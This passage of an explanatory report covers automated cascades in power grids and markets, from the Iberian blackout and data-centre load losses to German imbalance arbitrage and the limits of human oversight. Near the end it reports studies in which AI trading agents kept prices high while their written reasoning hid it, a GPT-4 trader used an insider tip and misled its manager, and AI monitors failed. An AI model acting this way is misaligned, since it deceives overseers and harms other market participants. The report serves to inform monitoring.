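More spinning mass would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". However, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Much of the necessary equipment was already installed but not in use. According to Morão, reactors in southern Spain able to absorb 2,700 Mvar, about sixteen times what the grid had lost at Granada, were not connected at 12:33:00. Staff had to switch them by hand, whereas about half of France's reactors can connect automatically. Conventional power stations also had unused capacity, but several had often failed to absorb as much reactive power as Spanish rules required, without penalty.

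The reconstruction has gaps. The panel could not explain most of the 928 MW of disconnections, and Modern Power Systems reports that, judging by the frequency, the true figure may have exceeded 1,100 MW. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) notes that some plant owners had no fault records to give the investigators. Responsibility is disputed. Red Eléctrica denies that it failed, and in April 2026 Spain's energy and competition regulator opened proceedings against it and several power companies. Bialek's August paper lists the results as unknown. Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

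### How much did the electricity market contribute?

The panel lists rapid reductions in output among the causes of the blackout. Its recommendations also include a warning about solar plants that quickly cut production after prices turn negative, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). At a negative price, a producer pays to deliver electricity, so many plants may stop at once, much as the batteries in the Belgian simulation switched together. If the plants operate at a fixed power factor, stopping together disturbs the voltage as well as the balance between supply and demand.

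Something like this seems to have happened earlier that morning. Solar output fell between 10:30 and 11:10 while voltages rose, and Balkan Green Energy News reports that the Spanish government's investigation gave negative prices as the probable reason. The evidence linking prices to the reductions at 12:32 is weaker. Market schedules had changed at 12:30, and in the 57 seconds from 12:32:00 exports to France fell by 1,030 MW. Morão attributes 480 MW of this to renewable plants whose output the operator could observe. The timing suggests that the new schedules played a part, but the panel's warning about negative prices is general and doesn't explain those reductions. The panel's list of causes includes neither trading software nor AI.

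Morão argues that trading in quarter-hours made the operators' work harder. With hourly schedules, the next change would have come at 13:00, 38 minutes after the second oscillation ended, instead of at 12:30. He does not consider quarter-hour trading the direct cause of the blackout. The benefit of hourly schedules is also uncertain, because they bring fewer but larger changes.

The market's slower effects may have mattered more. Cheap solar power displaces the conventional plants that control voltage, and Red Eléctrica has to pay to bring them back. Morão reports that the annual cost of these interventions rose from €240 million in 2019 to €1.2 billion in 2024, and that critics accused the operator of being too cautious. The cost and the criticism gave Red Eléctrica a reason to schedule fewer of these plants, although nobody has shown that cost determined its schedule on the evening of 27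 April.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Demand can disappear as suddenly as generation. When the voltage dips, a data centre's batteries take over at once to keep its computers running. The data centre usually returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an incident in which this rule interacted with another automatic control.

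At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. The automatic protection system switched the line off, then tried several times to switch it back on in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip. There were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

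At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. About 1,500 MW disconnected in all. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports some 60 separate connections that lost between 2 and 85 MW each, and none of these losses would have mattered much alone.

Both controls had worked as intended. If the line's controls had left more than a minute between the later attempts to reconnect it, the data centres' controls would not have counted three dips in a minute. NERC recommends that grid companies consider this when they choose the timing. However, a longer wait also keeps a line out of service for longer after a fault that clears by itself. In this case, frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitors.

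A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, puts the loss at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest event so far happened on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM and the local utility, Dominion. At 07:56 a wire came loose from its fitting on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The line's protection again worked correctly and tried to restore power. Within 24 seconds, data centres drawing 2,970 MW had switched to backup power. Another 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later. The net fall in demand on the grid was about 3,800 MW, less than the sum, perhaps because some data centres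 had already returned.

PJM says the first loss raised the voltage, which triggered the second. That would make this event a cascade, unlike the one in 2024, when data centres mainly reacted to the same voltage dips. But the failed line was also switched back on twice in the 15 seconds before the second loss, so new dips may have contributed. PJM also has not established whether counting rules were involved, and says only that the cause was probably how data centres respond to voltage disturbances.

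Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. Automatic controls helped this time. When the voltage got too high, relays lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which raise voltage. Nearby power plants also absorbed more reactive power without waiting for an instruction, which Spain's fixed-power-factor plants could not do.

### New rules for large electricity users

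In January 2025 NERC was still asking whether its rules should cover data centres. Its 2026 draft would require registration for sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. The connections that dropped out in July 2024 lost only about 25 MW each on average, but one site can have several connections, so it is unclear how many of the sites would be exempt.

US federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first standards for these sites by 31 December 2026. The standards should require grid companies to set conditions for connecting data centres and to collect the data they need to simulate how each one disconnects and recovers. They will not specify how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must withstand. NERC published a draft proposal on this eight days after the July event and expects to include it in a standard in 2027. PJM is considering its own requirements.

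Better simulations would help even before then. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but NERC says they have not traditionally planned for losing this much demand at once. The danger will probably also grow with the number of data centres, since a single fault can affect every site in the area.

### Where the comparison with markets holds, and where it fails

Relays and trading programs can both cause trouble by following sensible local rules that take no account of the effect on others. In the Flash Crash, many firms' programs had similar limits for pausing trading, so they withdrew their buy orders just when sellers needed them. In Spain, plants that were holding the voltage down disconnected because it was rising. Both events developed too quickly for people to correct.

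More varied settings would help less on a grid than in Kohli's simulated stock market, where they halved the worst falls. As in the five-plant example, relay settings have to be far enough apart that one disconnection does not trigger the next. Spain had little room to space them out, because it allowed the 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel wants Spain to keep to the usual European maximum of 420 kV, which would leave more room.

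Markets also recover in ways that grids can't. A falling price attracts buyers, but a grid can counter rising voltage only with equipment already installed to respond to it. An exchange can pause trading, as CME did in 2010, but operators can't pause a grid. After Spain's grid collapsed, they needed about 16 hours to restore it. They also can't simply stop relays from disconnecting equipment, because overvoltage can destroy it.

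Relays are easier to check and correct than trading programs that learn. A relay doesn't adapt to competitors or change its behaviour to earn more, so an engineer can read its setting, test it and correct it. Spain already had rules for these settings, but the panel found many that did not comply and recommends that grid operators check them.

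## Can trouble pass between financial markets and the grid?

Trouble in financial markets can reach a grid through prices, and a failed power plant can cost traders money within seconds. Most of the individual links between the two systems have appeared in real events or simulations, but there is no documented case of a bot-driven cascade passing from one system to the other and back. The closest case occurred within the German electricity market in June 2019, and the official accounts do not attribute it to bots.

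### Germany, June 2019: selling electricity that did not exist

The German grid ran dangerously short of power on 6, 12 and 25 June 2019. The worst day was 12 June, even though Germany had enough power plants available that day. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss Az. BK6-19-217* (2019), a decision by Germany's energy regulator, the shortfall peaked at about 9,700 MW, when the grid operators had 2,898 MW of secondary and tertiary reserves. The shortfall exceeded those reserves from about 10:00 to 16:00. The operators cut off customers who had agreed to this in advance, bought power on the exchange and took emergency help from neighbouring countries.

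Much of the problem came from the difference between two prices. A company whose customers needed more electricity than it had bought could buy the rest on the intraday market, or leave the shortfall and pay the imbalance price. For the quarter-hour from 11:45, electricity traded at up to €1,300 per MWh, while the imbalance price was €376.57. A company that was 10 MW short needed 2.5 MWh, which would have cost €3,250 at the highest market price but only €941 at the imbalance price. The law required companies to balance their schedules even when paying the imbalance price was cheaper.

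A trader could also sell electricity it did not have. Selling 2.5 MWh at €1,300 and paying the imbalance price for failing to deliver it would have earned €2,309. The buyer's schedule then balances on paper, but no power plant has raised its output, so the grid is still as short of electricity as before. The four German grid operators had themselves bought electricity to support the grid, and in their first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), they urged an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered it.

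Two rules should have made this unprofitable. The first kept the imbalance price from falling below the average intraday price when the grid was short. But that average came from hourly contracts, while companies usually correct their schedules with quarter-hour ones. Between 11:00 and 12:00, the average was only €114.05. The second rule added a surcharge of 50%, and at least €100 per MWh, when the operators used more than 80% of their contracted reserves. On 12 June their emergency measures brought usage back below 80%, which made it cheaper for companies to stay short. As a result, the surcharge applied in only 10 of the 24 quarter-hours in which the shortfall exceeded the reserves.

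An earlier reform had also weakened the incentive to stay in balance. In October 2017 a reserve bid of €77,777 per MWh pushed the imbalance price above €24,000. To prevent a repeat, Bundesnetzagentur changed how operators chose reserves. This made reserve energy cheaper, which also lowered the cost of being out of balance.

No official figure shows how much of the shortfall came from arbitrage, meaning trades that exploited the gap between the two prices. In their first analysis, the operators attributed the shortfalls on 6 and 12 June mainly to wrong wind forecasts, when a storm front moved quickly across the country. On 25 June there was no comparable forecasting error, and they considered trading behaviour decisive. Bundesnetzagentur found that companies' deviations coincided with intraday prices well above the imbalance price. The timing doesn't prove that the price gap caused the deviations,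 since a shortage also raises prices. On 12 June, EPEX's intraday market was also closed for maintenance from 9:00 until 10:45. The regulator thought this had little influence because EPEX had announced it and the peak came later, but by the regulator's own figures the shortfall had already exceeded the reserves for about 45 minutes when trading resumed.

The evidence against particular companies is firmer. Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that five had neglected their balancing duties and so contributed to the shortfalls. The regulator also searched more than 100 million trading and balancing records and identified 21 suspicious trading situations (Bundesnetzagentur, *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances*, 2020). It later fined Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax Energy €175,000 for offering electricity that they neither had nor meant to obtain (Bundesnetzagentur,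 *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market*, 2021). The fines could still be appealed when they were announced.

Statkraft, one of the five companies, pointed to a different weakness. On 25 June the published balance suggested a surplus on the grid because market participants did not know about the operators' emergency measures, so a company that tried to help would have made the shortage worse. Statkraft had an obvious interest in this argument, but the same kind of error occurred in the Belgian simulation, where batteries reacted to an imbalance that no longer existed.

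Harmful arbitrage in June 2019 is therefore *observed*, though its size is unknown. The role of bots is *only argued*. Companies could already buy forecasts of the imbalance price. A bot that compared such a forecast with the intraday price, and had no rule against leaving a gap, would have made the same choice as the traders and repeated it every quarter-hour.

From February 2020, the surcharge depended on the size of the imbalance, regardless of how the operators corrected it. The Bundesnetzagentur admitted that this change alone would not have prevented the arbitrage, and told the operators to propose a better link to exchange prices.

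### Customers who switch with the price

Financial markets can also affect the grid through customers. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to earn newly issued coins. Electricity is usually their largest running cost, and they can switch off quickly without spoiling a product. Suppose a mining machine draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.072 MWh a day, and earns $3.60 a day. Ignoring other costs, the highest electricity price at which it should run is

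$$p^* = \frac{\text{daily earnings}}{\text{daily consumption}} = \frac{3.60}{0.072} = \$50 \text{ per MWh}$$

Software can switch off a whole site when the power price rises above a threshold. Machines of the same model have nearly the same threshold, so sites with different owners can switch off at the same time. Older machines use more electricity for the same work and switch off at lower prices, which spreads out the response.

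Bitcoin miners in Texas have switched off together. During a heat wave in July 2022, they shut down more than 1,000 MW, according to the state's mining association. The incentive can be strong. In August 2023, Riot Platforms earned about $32 million in electricity credits for using less power and standing ready to do so, more than the value of the bitcoin it mined that month.

Cutting demand helps when power is scarce, but the speed matters. On a grid with 60 gigawatts of spinning machines and an *H* of 5 seconds, losing 1,000 MW of demand in one second would raise the frequency by about 0.1 Hz a second until other equipment responded. If the miners cut their demand over ten minutes, power plants could reduce their output to match. The same problem arises in reverse when the price drops and the miners all switch back on. Other customers can also act together. If 200,000 electric cars start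 charging at 7 kilowatts when a cheap tariff begins at midnight, demand jumps by 1,400 MW.

A crash in crypto markets could cause some miners to stop even if the electricity price stayed the same. If bitcoin fell by 18%, the threshold in the example would drop from $50 to $41, and miners paying between those prices would have a reason to switch off. This route from a financial crash to the grid is *only argued*. The shutdown would also be temporary for many miners, because Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks, and the remaining machines earn more once others have left.

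### Bots that trade on a power failure

When a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency drops, and anyone with a good enough sensor can detect the drop from a wall socket. The market usually learns the details later. Bowcutt, Denvir and colleagues, in *Assessing the potential profitability of automated power market trading using event signals*, put the average delay before an official outage notice at 15 minutes. Sensors can detect the failure in under a minute, which leaves time for a trading bot to buy electricity before the price has fully adjusted.

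The study tested this on British data from August 2022 to June 2023. It used 90 signals of events above 300 MW that lowered the frequency, including some false alarms. In 58 cases the apparent cause was a power plant, in 10 a cable importing power from abroad and in 22 the transmission network. After each signal, a simulated program bought 50 MWh in one of the next two half-hour delivery periods. The researchers compared this with spreading the same purchase evenly over the remaining trading time, so the gain from acting early was

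$$\text{gain} = 50 \times (\bar{p} - p_R)$$

where *p̄* is the average price of trades after the event, weighted by volume, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is the price available after a reaction time of *R* seconds.

On 8 June 2023 an import cable failed while power for 11:00 to 11:30 was trading at about £47 per MWh. The price had risen to £90 by the time the official notice appeared, and it reached £110. Trades after the failure averaged £87.18. Depending on its speed, the program would have paid between £50 and £75 per MWh and saved between £609 and £1,859.

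Across all 90 events, the strategy beat the slower purchases when it reacted within 30 seconds. The gain was up to 20 times larger when it reacted in less than 10 seconds, but the strategy lost money on average when it took more than 50. It made a small loss on transmission network events even with a 10-second reaction, perhaps because many were brief and left the supply of electricity unchanged.

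These profits are *simulated*, although the rise in prices after grid failures is *observed*. The program found the offer it needed in the order book in 163 of 180 half-hours, but the researchers did not model how buying 50 MWh would use up several offers and raise the price. They also did not test what happens when many bots receive the same signal. Bowcutt and colleagues all worked for the two companies whose sensors and trading software they used, and those companies may use the findings for marketing.

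Such bots could help, because when prices rise early, the operators of other power plants learn sooner that their output is valuable. But the company whose plant has failed must buy replacement power, and faster traders may already have taken the cheapest offers. If several bots buy at once, the price could briefly rise further than the lost power warrants.

Batteries that provide containment reserve also pass disturbances on to the market when they trade to restore their charge, but the amounts are small. Germany bought 570 MW of this reserve in 2023, according to figures cited by Zhang and colleagues. If batteries supplied all of it and the frequency stayed 0.1 Hz too low for 15 minutes, they would feed in about 71 MWh. EPEX's intraday markets across Europe handled roughly 27,500 MWh in an average hour of 2025. Buying back the 71 MWh would barely move prices on a normal day, but it could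 move them more if few sellers remained.

### From a price spike to a demand for cash

Power prices can cause wider financial trouble through *margin calls*, which are demands for more collateral. A clearing house issues these calls. It is a company that stands between buyers and sellers of futures and guarantees payment if one of them defaults. It takes a deposit from each side and usually settles gains and losses daily.

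Suppose a generator has sold futures for 100 MW in every hour of next year at €100 per MWh, or 876,000 MWh in total. If the futures price rises to €150, the generator loses €43.8 million on the contract and must pay it now, although its power plant will offset the loss by earning the extra €50 per MWh next year. The clearing house may also ask for a larger deposit because prices have become less predictable. If the generator can't borrow the cash, it has to sell other assets or buy back its futures, and buying them back pushes the price up further.

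The 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing, which handles Nordic power futures, is an *observed* case. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September it widened by about 17 times its usual daily movement. Aas could not meet the margin call, and the clearing house closed out his positions. The losses exceeded his collateral by €114 million. A fund that other trading firms had paid into covered €107 million and Nasdaq paid the rest, so companies with no part in the bet lost money within days. The price move followed changes in the weather outlook and the cost of carbon permits, not a failure on the grid, and no account of the case identifies trading bots as the cause.

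The same mechanism operated on a far larger scale in 2022, after Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe. Because gas-fired plants often set the power price, electricity futures rose with gas. The Norwegian energy company Equinor estimated that margin calls across European energy markets could reach about $1.5 trillion. The estimate was rough, and Equinor wanted governments to help, but the shortage of cash was real. Over a weekend in early September, before markets reopened, Sweden announced guarantees of up to 250 billion kronor for power companies, and Finland prepared a €10 billion programme of loans and guarantees.

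Both cases show that energy prices can cause financial stress for companies that would be solvent if they had more time. Neither began with a sudden grid fault. A failed plant may raise prices for an evening, but a margin call on next year's futures depends on what traders expect power to cost next year.

### Shared buildings and shared cloud services

Markets and energy companies also depend on some of the same physical infrastructure. CME, the exchange that paused E-mini trading in 2010, runs its electronic markets from a data centre near Chicago. TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure* reports that trading in crude oil, gold and Nasdaq 100 futures stopped when the cooling there failed on 27 November 2025. Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted trading in currencies and bonds, and lasted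 longer than a similar halt in 2019. Futures reopened at 7:30 am Chicago time the next day, according to The Trade's *CME Group markets remain halted* (2025).

CyrusOne, the building's operator, said the failure happened because staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne told clients about technical problems at 4:19 a.m. on the 27th, about 12 hours before the failure stopped the markets. Fortune (2025) describes engineers restarting chillers at limited capacity and bringing in temporary equipment. Trading firms with computers in the building also had problems, according to Data Center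 Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*, so having a separate program did not protect them.

A failure at one building has been *observed* to stop trading in many markets at once. The grid did not cause the CME halt, but the case suggests that backup power is not enough, because computers that still have electricity must shut down if their cooling stops. A grid disturbance that disrupted a data centre's chillers could have the same result, though this is *only argued* from the CME case.

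The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region, where many companies rent computers, began with a conflict between automated programs. Other programs in the region find a database service called DynamoDB by looking up its address. One Amazon program prepared lists of current addresses, and several identical programs installed them, so that updates would continue if one failed.

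Amazon later explained that one of the installing programs had become unusually slow. Meanwhile another installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow program then replaced the new list with its old one, relying on an outdated check that its list was newer than the one in use. The second program deleted the old list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no address at all. Both programs had followed their rules. The automation could not repair the result, so staff had to restore the addresses by hand.

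That took less than three hours, but dependent services had trouble for most of the day. Customers of the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood were among those affected. Disruption to finance from a shared cloud service is *observed*, but a simultaneous effect on the grid is *only argued*. Grid operators generally run their most important controls on their own systems, while autobidders and trading software are more likely to use a public cloud. If an autobidder loses its connection, its batteries may stop or keep following their last instructions, and many could respond the same way at once if they share a supplier.

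### One chain from a grid fault and back

Suppose a large British power plant fails on a cold evening, and the shortage eventually leads a supplier to sell assets and lose its ability to trade. The complete chain might look like this:

| Link | Likely time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The plant fails and the frequency falls | Seconds | Observed |
| Bots detect the fall and buy, and the intraday price jumps | Seconds to minutes | Price rises observed, gains from fast trading simulated by Bowcutt and colleagues |
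| Traders expect a long shortage and futures rise | Hours to weeks | Observed when fuel was scarce in 2022, only argued for one plant failure |
| Clearing houses demand more collateral | Usually within a day | Observed in 2018 and 2022 |
| A company short of cash has to sell or close its positions | Days | Observed in the 2018 default |
| The company can no longer correct its schedule, and the grid falls short | Minutes to hours after it loses access to trading | Only argued |

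The last link, from the company to the grid, is the weakest. Selling next winter's futures does not change what any power plant produces tonight. For the trouble to reach the grid, the company would have to lose access to the short-term market while its customers kept using electricity. Suppose those customers need 500 MW and the company has already bought 450 MW for delivery. If that purchase still stands, the grid is short by only 50 MW. Nearly 60 such companies would have to fail in the same hour to exhaust reserves the size of Germany's in June 2019.

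Some reactions in the chain take seconds, but others take days, which gives people a chance to interrupt it, as Sweden and Finland did in 2022. An exchange halt or a cloud failure could shorten that time by preventing companies from closing positions or replacing missing electricity. But neither the CME halt nor the Amazon outage set off such a chain.

No known event has completed this chain, and no other full two-way cascade driven by bots has been documented. The German loop was much shorter. A shortage on the grid raised the intraday price, and the high price gave companies a reason to remain short or to sell power they did not have. This required only an imbalance price that was too low, without margin calls or forced selling. It is the more plausible route to a two-way failure involving bots, because their owners use them to compare two prices and take the better one.

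## Why is this behaviour hard for human operators to see?

There is still no official figure for how much traders contributed to Germany's power shortages of June 2019, even after a huge search of trading records. Investigators of other incidents have had similar trouble, because the programs had usually finished running before anyone could look, and each company held only part of the evidence or had never recorded it.

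### Over in seconds, explained months later

The E-mini fell for 13 minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010, and US regulators published their full findings 147 days later. The Iberian blackout took 84 seconds, from the first reductions in output to the loss of the last link with France. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the expert panel began work two weeks later, published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and explained the causes on 20 March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout. The factual report alone drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data and over 75 experts, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

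Some of this delay came from trouble getting data and had little to do with how complicated the blackout was. *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (Modern Power Systems, 2025) reports that the panel received data promptly from Portugal and France but struggled to get good data from several Spanish network companies and power producers. The panel now wants permanent rules for sharing data, so that legal negotiations don't hold up the next inquiry. Meanwhile, operators have to run the same system without knowing exactly what went wrong.

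Share trading now has better records. In 2010 US regulators had to piece orders together from the separate files of exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered a Consolidated Audit Trail, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It links the records of each order, from the customer's broker through one or more exchanges to a trade or cancellation. It covers US shares and options but not futures, so anyone investigating a second Flash Crash would still have to combine its data with CME's records of E-mini futures.

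Even complete order records do not always show what caused a crash. Researchers with detailed E-mini records still disagree about what triggered the Flash Crash. Investigators could explain the pace of Waddell & Reed's selling because its program followed a written rule. Causes are harder to find when AI agents place the orders. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that an audit trail shows what an AI agent ordered but not why, because nobody wrote down the logic behind the order.

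### What the grid's sensors missed

Many grid measurements reach the control room only every few seconds, which is too slow to show some of what happened in Spain. The first oscillation that morning completed a swing every 1.6 seconds. A sensor that reports every four seconds would miss two full swings between readings and show a slower oscillation that did not exist. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) avoids this by measuring the alternating-current wave many times a second. It also stamps each reading with a precise time, so engineers can compare readings from distant places.

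Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because Spain had too few phasor measurement units (PMUs), a type of grid sensor. However, *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) uses archived PMU data to show how both oscillations developed, so the sensors evidently captured the broad movement of the grid. The behaviour of individual plants is much less clear.

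Even a good sensor can leave it unclear which event caused the other. When the first plants near Badajoz disconnected, a phasor measurement unit (PMU) recorded 435.4 kilovolts (kV) on the main grid, just above the 435 kV limit up to which plants had to stay connected. But a PMU calculates each reading from a short stretch of the voltage wave. If the voltage was 434.8 kV before the disconnection and 436 kV after it, a stretch that covered both equally would also give 435.4 kV. As the panel warned, the reading can't show whether high voltage disconnected the plants or their disconnection raised the voltage.

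The panel also could not determine the exact order of events. WattClarity quotes its explanation that many happened too close together and some clocks were poorly synchronised. Some plants disconnected in parts of the network that Red Eléctrica could not fully observe, so the panel had to estimate their size. Power Magazine reports that the panel learned about rooftop solar systems partly from two manufacturers of the inverters that connect them to the grid, because neither the national operator nor the local ones monitored most of these systems.

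Outside researchers had even less data, because the operators did not release their official measurements, according to Lara, Kroposki and colleagues in *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*. The voltage data available for independent analysis came from sensors in Portugal and Italy, although the cascade began in Spain. Averaging can also hide the problem in good measurements, as it hid the minute-by-minute swings in the Belgian simulation.

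### Each company sees only its own program

The Dutch markets regulator AFM warns that trading models can amplify one another and produce outcomes that "no single participant can foresee or control". Suppose ten battery owners each hold a tenth of a region's capacity. Each owner sees only its own bids and the market price. A software supplier may see all its customers' bids but no one else's. The regulator sees every bid, but each is recorded under the name of the battery's owner rather than the software supplier.

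Concentration is commonly measured by squaring each company's share of the market and adding up the results. A market with ten equal-sized owners scores 0.10, which looks very competitive. But if six of them rent their software from one supplier and four from another, the score by supplier is 0.52. Australia's published bids don't name the software, so Eschenbaum had to work it out from other sources. In EU financial markets, order records carry a code for the algorithm that made a decision, but each firm assigns its own codes, so they don't show whether two firms use the same language model.

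Ren and colleagues reviewed what studies of language-model trading agents record, and asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision without relying on the agent's own explanation. They illustrate the problem with a fictional case. A false headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia reaches an agent, which stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. The agent buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. Each kind of record would help, but only up to a point:

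| Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The agent cited the upgrade and was 90% confident | Whether this was the real reason |
| Inputs with times and sources | The headline arrived on day 1 but was not in the original news feed | Whether the agent relied on it |
| Memory log | The agent read the stored belief before both purchases | Whether other firms' agents stored it too |
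| Approvals | The head of the desk approved the day 5 order | What that person knew about the headline |
| Broker's statement | The firm owns 2,800 shares, not the 3,000 in the agent's own book | How the agent used the wrong figure |

None of the studies in the survey recorded all five things needed to reconstruct a decision: inputs, reasoning, the link from an order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete studies recorded three. Reasoning text was among the most common records, probably because it is the easiest to save. Records of approvals, and evidence from brokers or exchanges, were among the rarest. These were research projects, so trading firms may keep better records in private.

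Running the agent again on the same inputs gives operators only limited help in understanding a trade. In one experiment that the survey describes, leading models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models almost always repeated theirs, but their answers were right only 20% to 42% of the time. The supplier may also have updated the model since the trade, so a different answer could come from chance, a new version or a changed input.

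Even a perfect log would cover only one firm. If agents at 50 firms read the same false headline and bought the same share, each log would show one purchase with a sensible reason, but not the other 49. Ren and colleagues conclude that no single firm's records can reveal herding or collusion. They found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

### High profits and written reasons are weak evidence

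Even data from every firm would need interpreting. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou stress that profits above the competitive level don't prove tacit collusion. Some of their simulated generators earned such profits from congested power lines, and a trading program may earn them by forecasting better than its rivals. A market's failure to settle at the competitive outcome that theory predicts doesn't prove collusion either, because realistic market models rarely settle there.

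Human operators could see this behaviour more easily if AI agents revealed it in their reasoning, which many language models write out before they act. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models that set prices in simulated markets. They compared what each model wrote with what influenced its prices, and checked whether it behaved as cooperatively or competitively as it said it would.

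The model with the highest profits wrote openly about cooperating but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. Another model gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices and also kept them high, so a regulator who trusted accurate explanations would have cleared it. Looking for suspicious language would not have caught a third, much smaller model, which earned slightly more than the competitive profit without ever writing about cooperation.

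Lee and Park measured collusion by profit alone, so by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's standard they did not prove that any of the models colluded. Each model also played only against copies of itself. Their warning about monitoring doesn't depend on whether the behaviour counts as collusion, because the text did not reliably separate the models that kept prices high from those that competed.

Written reasoning can also raise false alarms, as with the price wars that Tran and Yu's models described but never started. An agent may also conceal why it acted. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, received an insider tip while acting as a trader. It used the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different explanation. Investigators can still use written reasoning to decide where to look, but they need to check it against what the agent did.

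### Would a human in the loop be enough?

Firms and regulators often answer these worries by promising a *human in the loop*, a person who approves or can stop what a program does. Whether that helps depends on how long the person has and what they can see:

| Event | Time to act | Who could have acted | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 13 minutes | The fund that was selling | Its own sales and the price, but not that most buyers would soon resell |
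| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Knight's staff | 97 emails about the error, none designed as an alert |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz losses | Red Eléctrica's control room | Rising voltage, but not most small solar panels |
| Virginia data centres, 2026 | 67 seconds between the two losses | PJM's control room | A sudden fall in demand, but not how each site would respond |
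| Batteries holding back power in Australia | Months | Owners and the regulator | Every bid, but not the software behind it |

Nobody could realistically have saved the Spanish grid by hand once the Granada transformer had disconnected. At 12:32 Spain had only about 58% of its voltage-lowering reactor capacity connected, and ENTSO-E says manual switching was too slow to add the rest. An operator would have had to notice the voltage rising, choose a reactor and switch it in within 19 seconds. After the Badajoz losses, only about one second remained to act. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the final report reached the same conclusion, that there was very little time to act.

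Knight's staff had far more time, but they did not know which program was at fault. A battery owner in Australia has time to study last month's bids but can still find nothing wrong, because each bid looks reasonable unless someone compares it with the bids of other batteries that use the same software. Human operators can therefore miss a problem because they lack time or because they lack information, and a faster alarm helps only when they lack time.

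Approving every action in advance isn't practical either. At ten seconds each, reviewing the roughly 200,000 daily bid changes in Australia's electricity market would take around 70 people working eight-hour days without a break. Each reviewer would also see only one bid at a time. In Ren and colleagues' example, a person approved the second purchase, which was based on a false headline.

In June, the Bank of England's Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She argued that regulators should ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The AFM still considers human oversight essential and holds firms fully responsible for their models. The two positions are compatible if oversight means checking a program's goals, data and behaviour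 over time, but probably not if it means approving each order.

The evidence so far that another AI model could supervise these systems well is poor. In a simulation described in the survey, language models that monitored trading agents relied partly on names that gave away each agent's role. They became much less accurate when the researchers removed the names, and a simple statistical detector did better.

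### Monitoring that could work

The cheapest improvement would be a register of suppliers. Firms would use a shared set of codes to label each automated order or bid with its software, version and any underlying language model. A regulator could then calculate concentration by supplier and examine regions where one product exceeds a 30% share, the level above which Eschenbaum found restraint. A register would be less useful for predicting crashes, because supplier concentration did not predict market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation.

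For herding, regulators could use a measure that the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny developed for fund managers:

$$H = |p - \bar{p}| - A$$

Here *p* is the proportion of traders buying a particular share, *p̄* is the proportion buying across all shares, and *A* is the gap that chance alone would produce. If 40 of the 50 agents that traded a share were buying, while half of all trades that day were purchases, the gap is 0.30. Chance accounts for about 0.06, so *H* is 0.24. The calculation is easy for anyone who has every firm's trades. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied it to live trading by AI agents. They suggest starting with public contests in which agents trade on a blockchain, where anyone can verify the trades.

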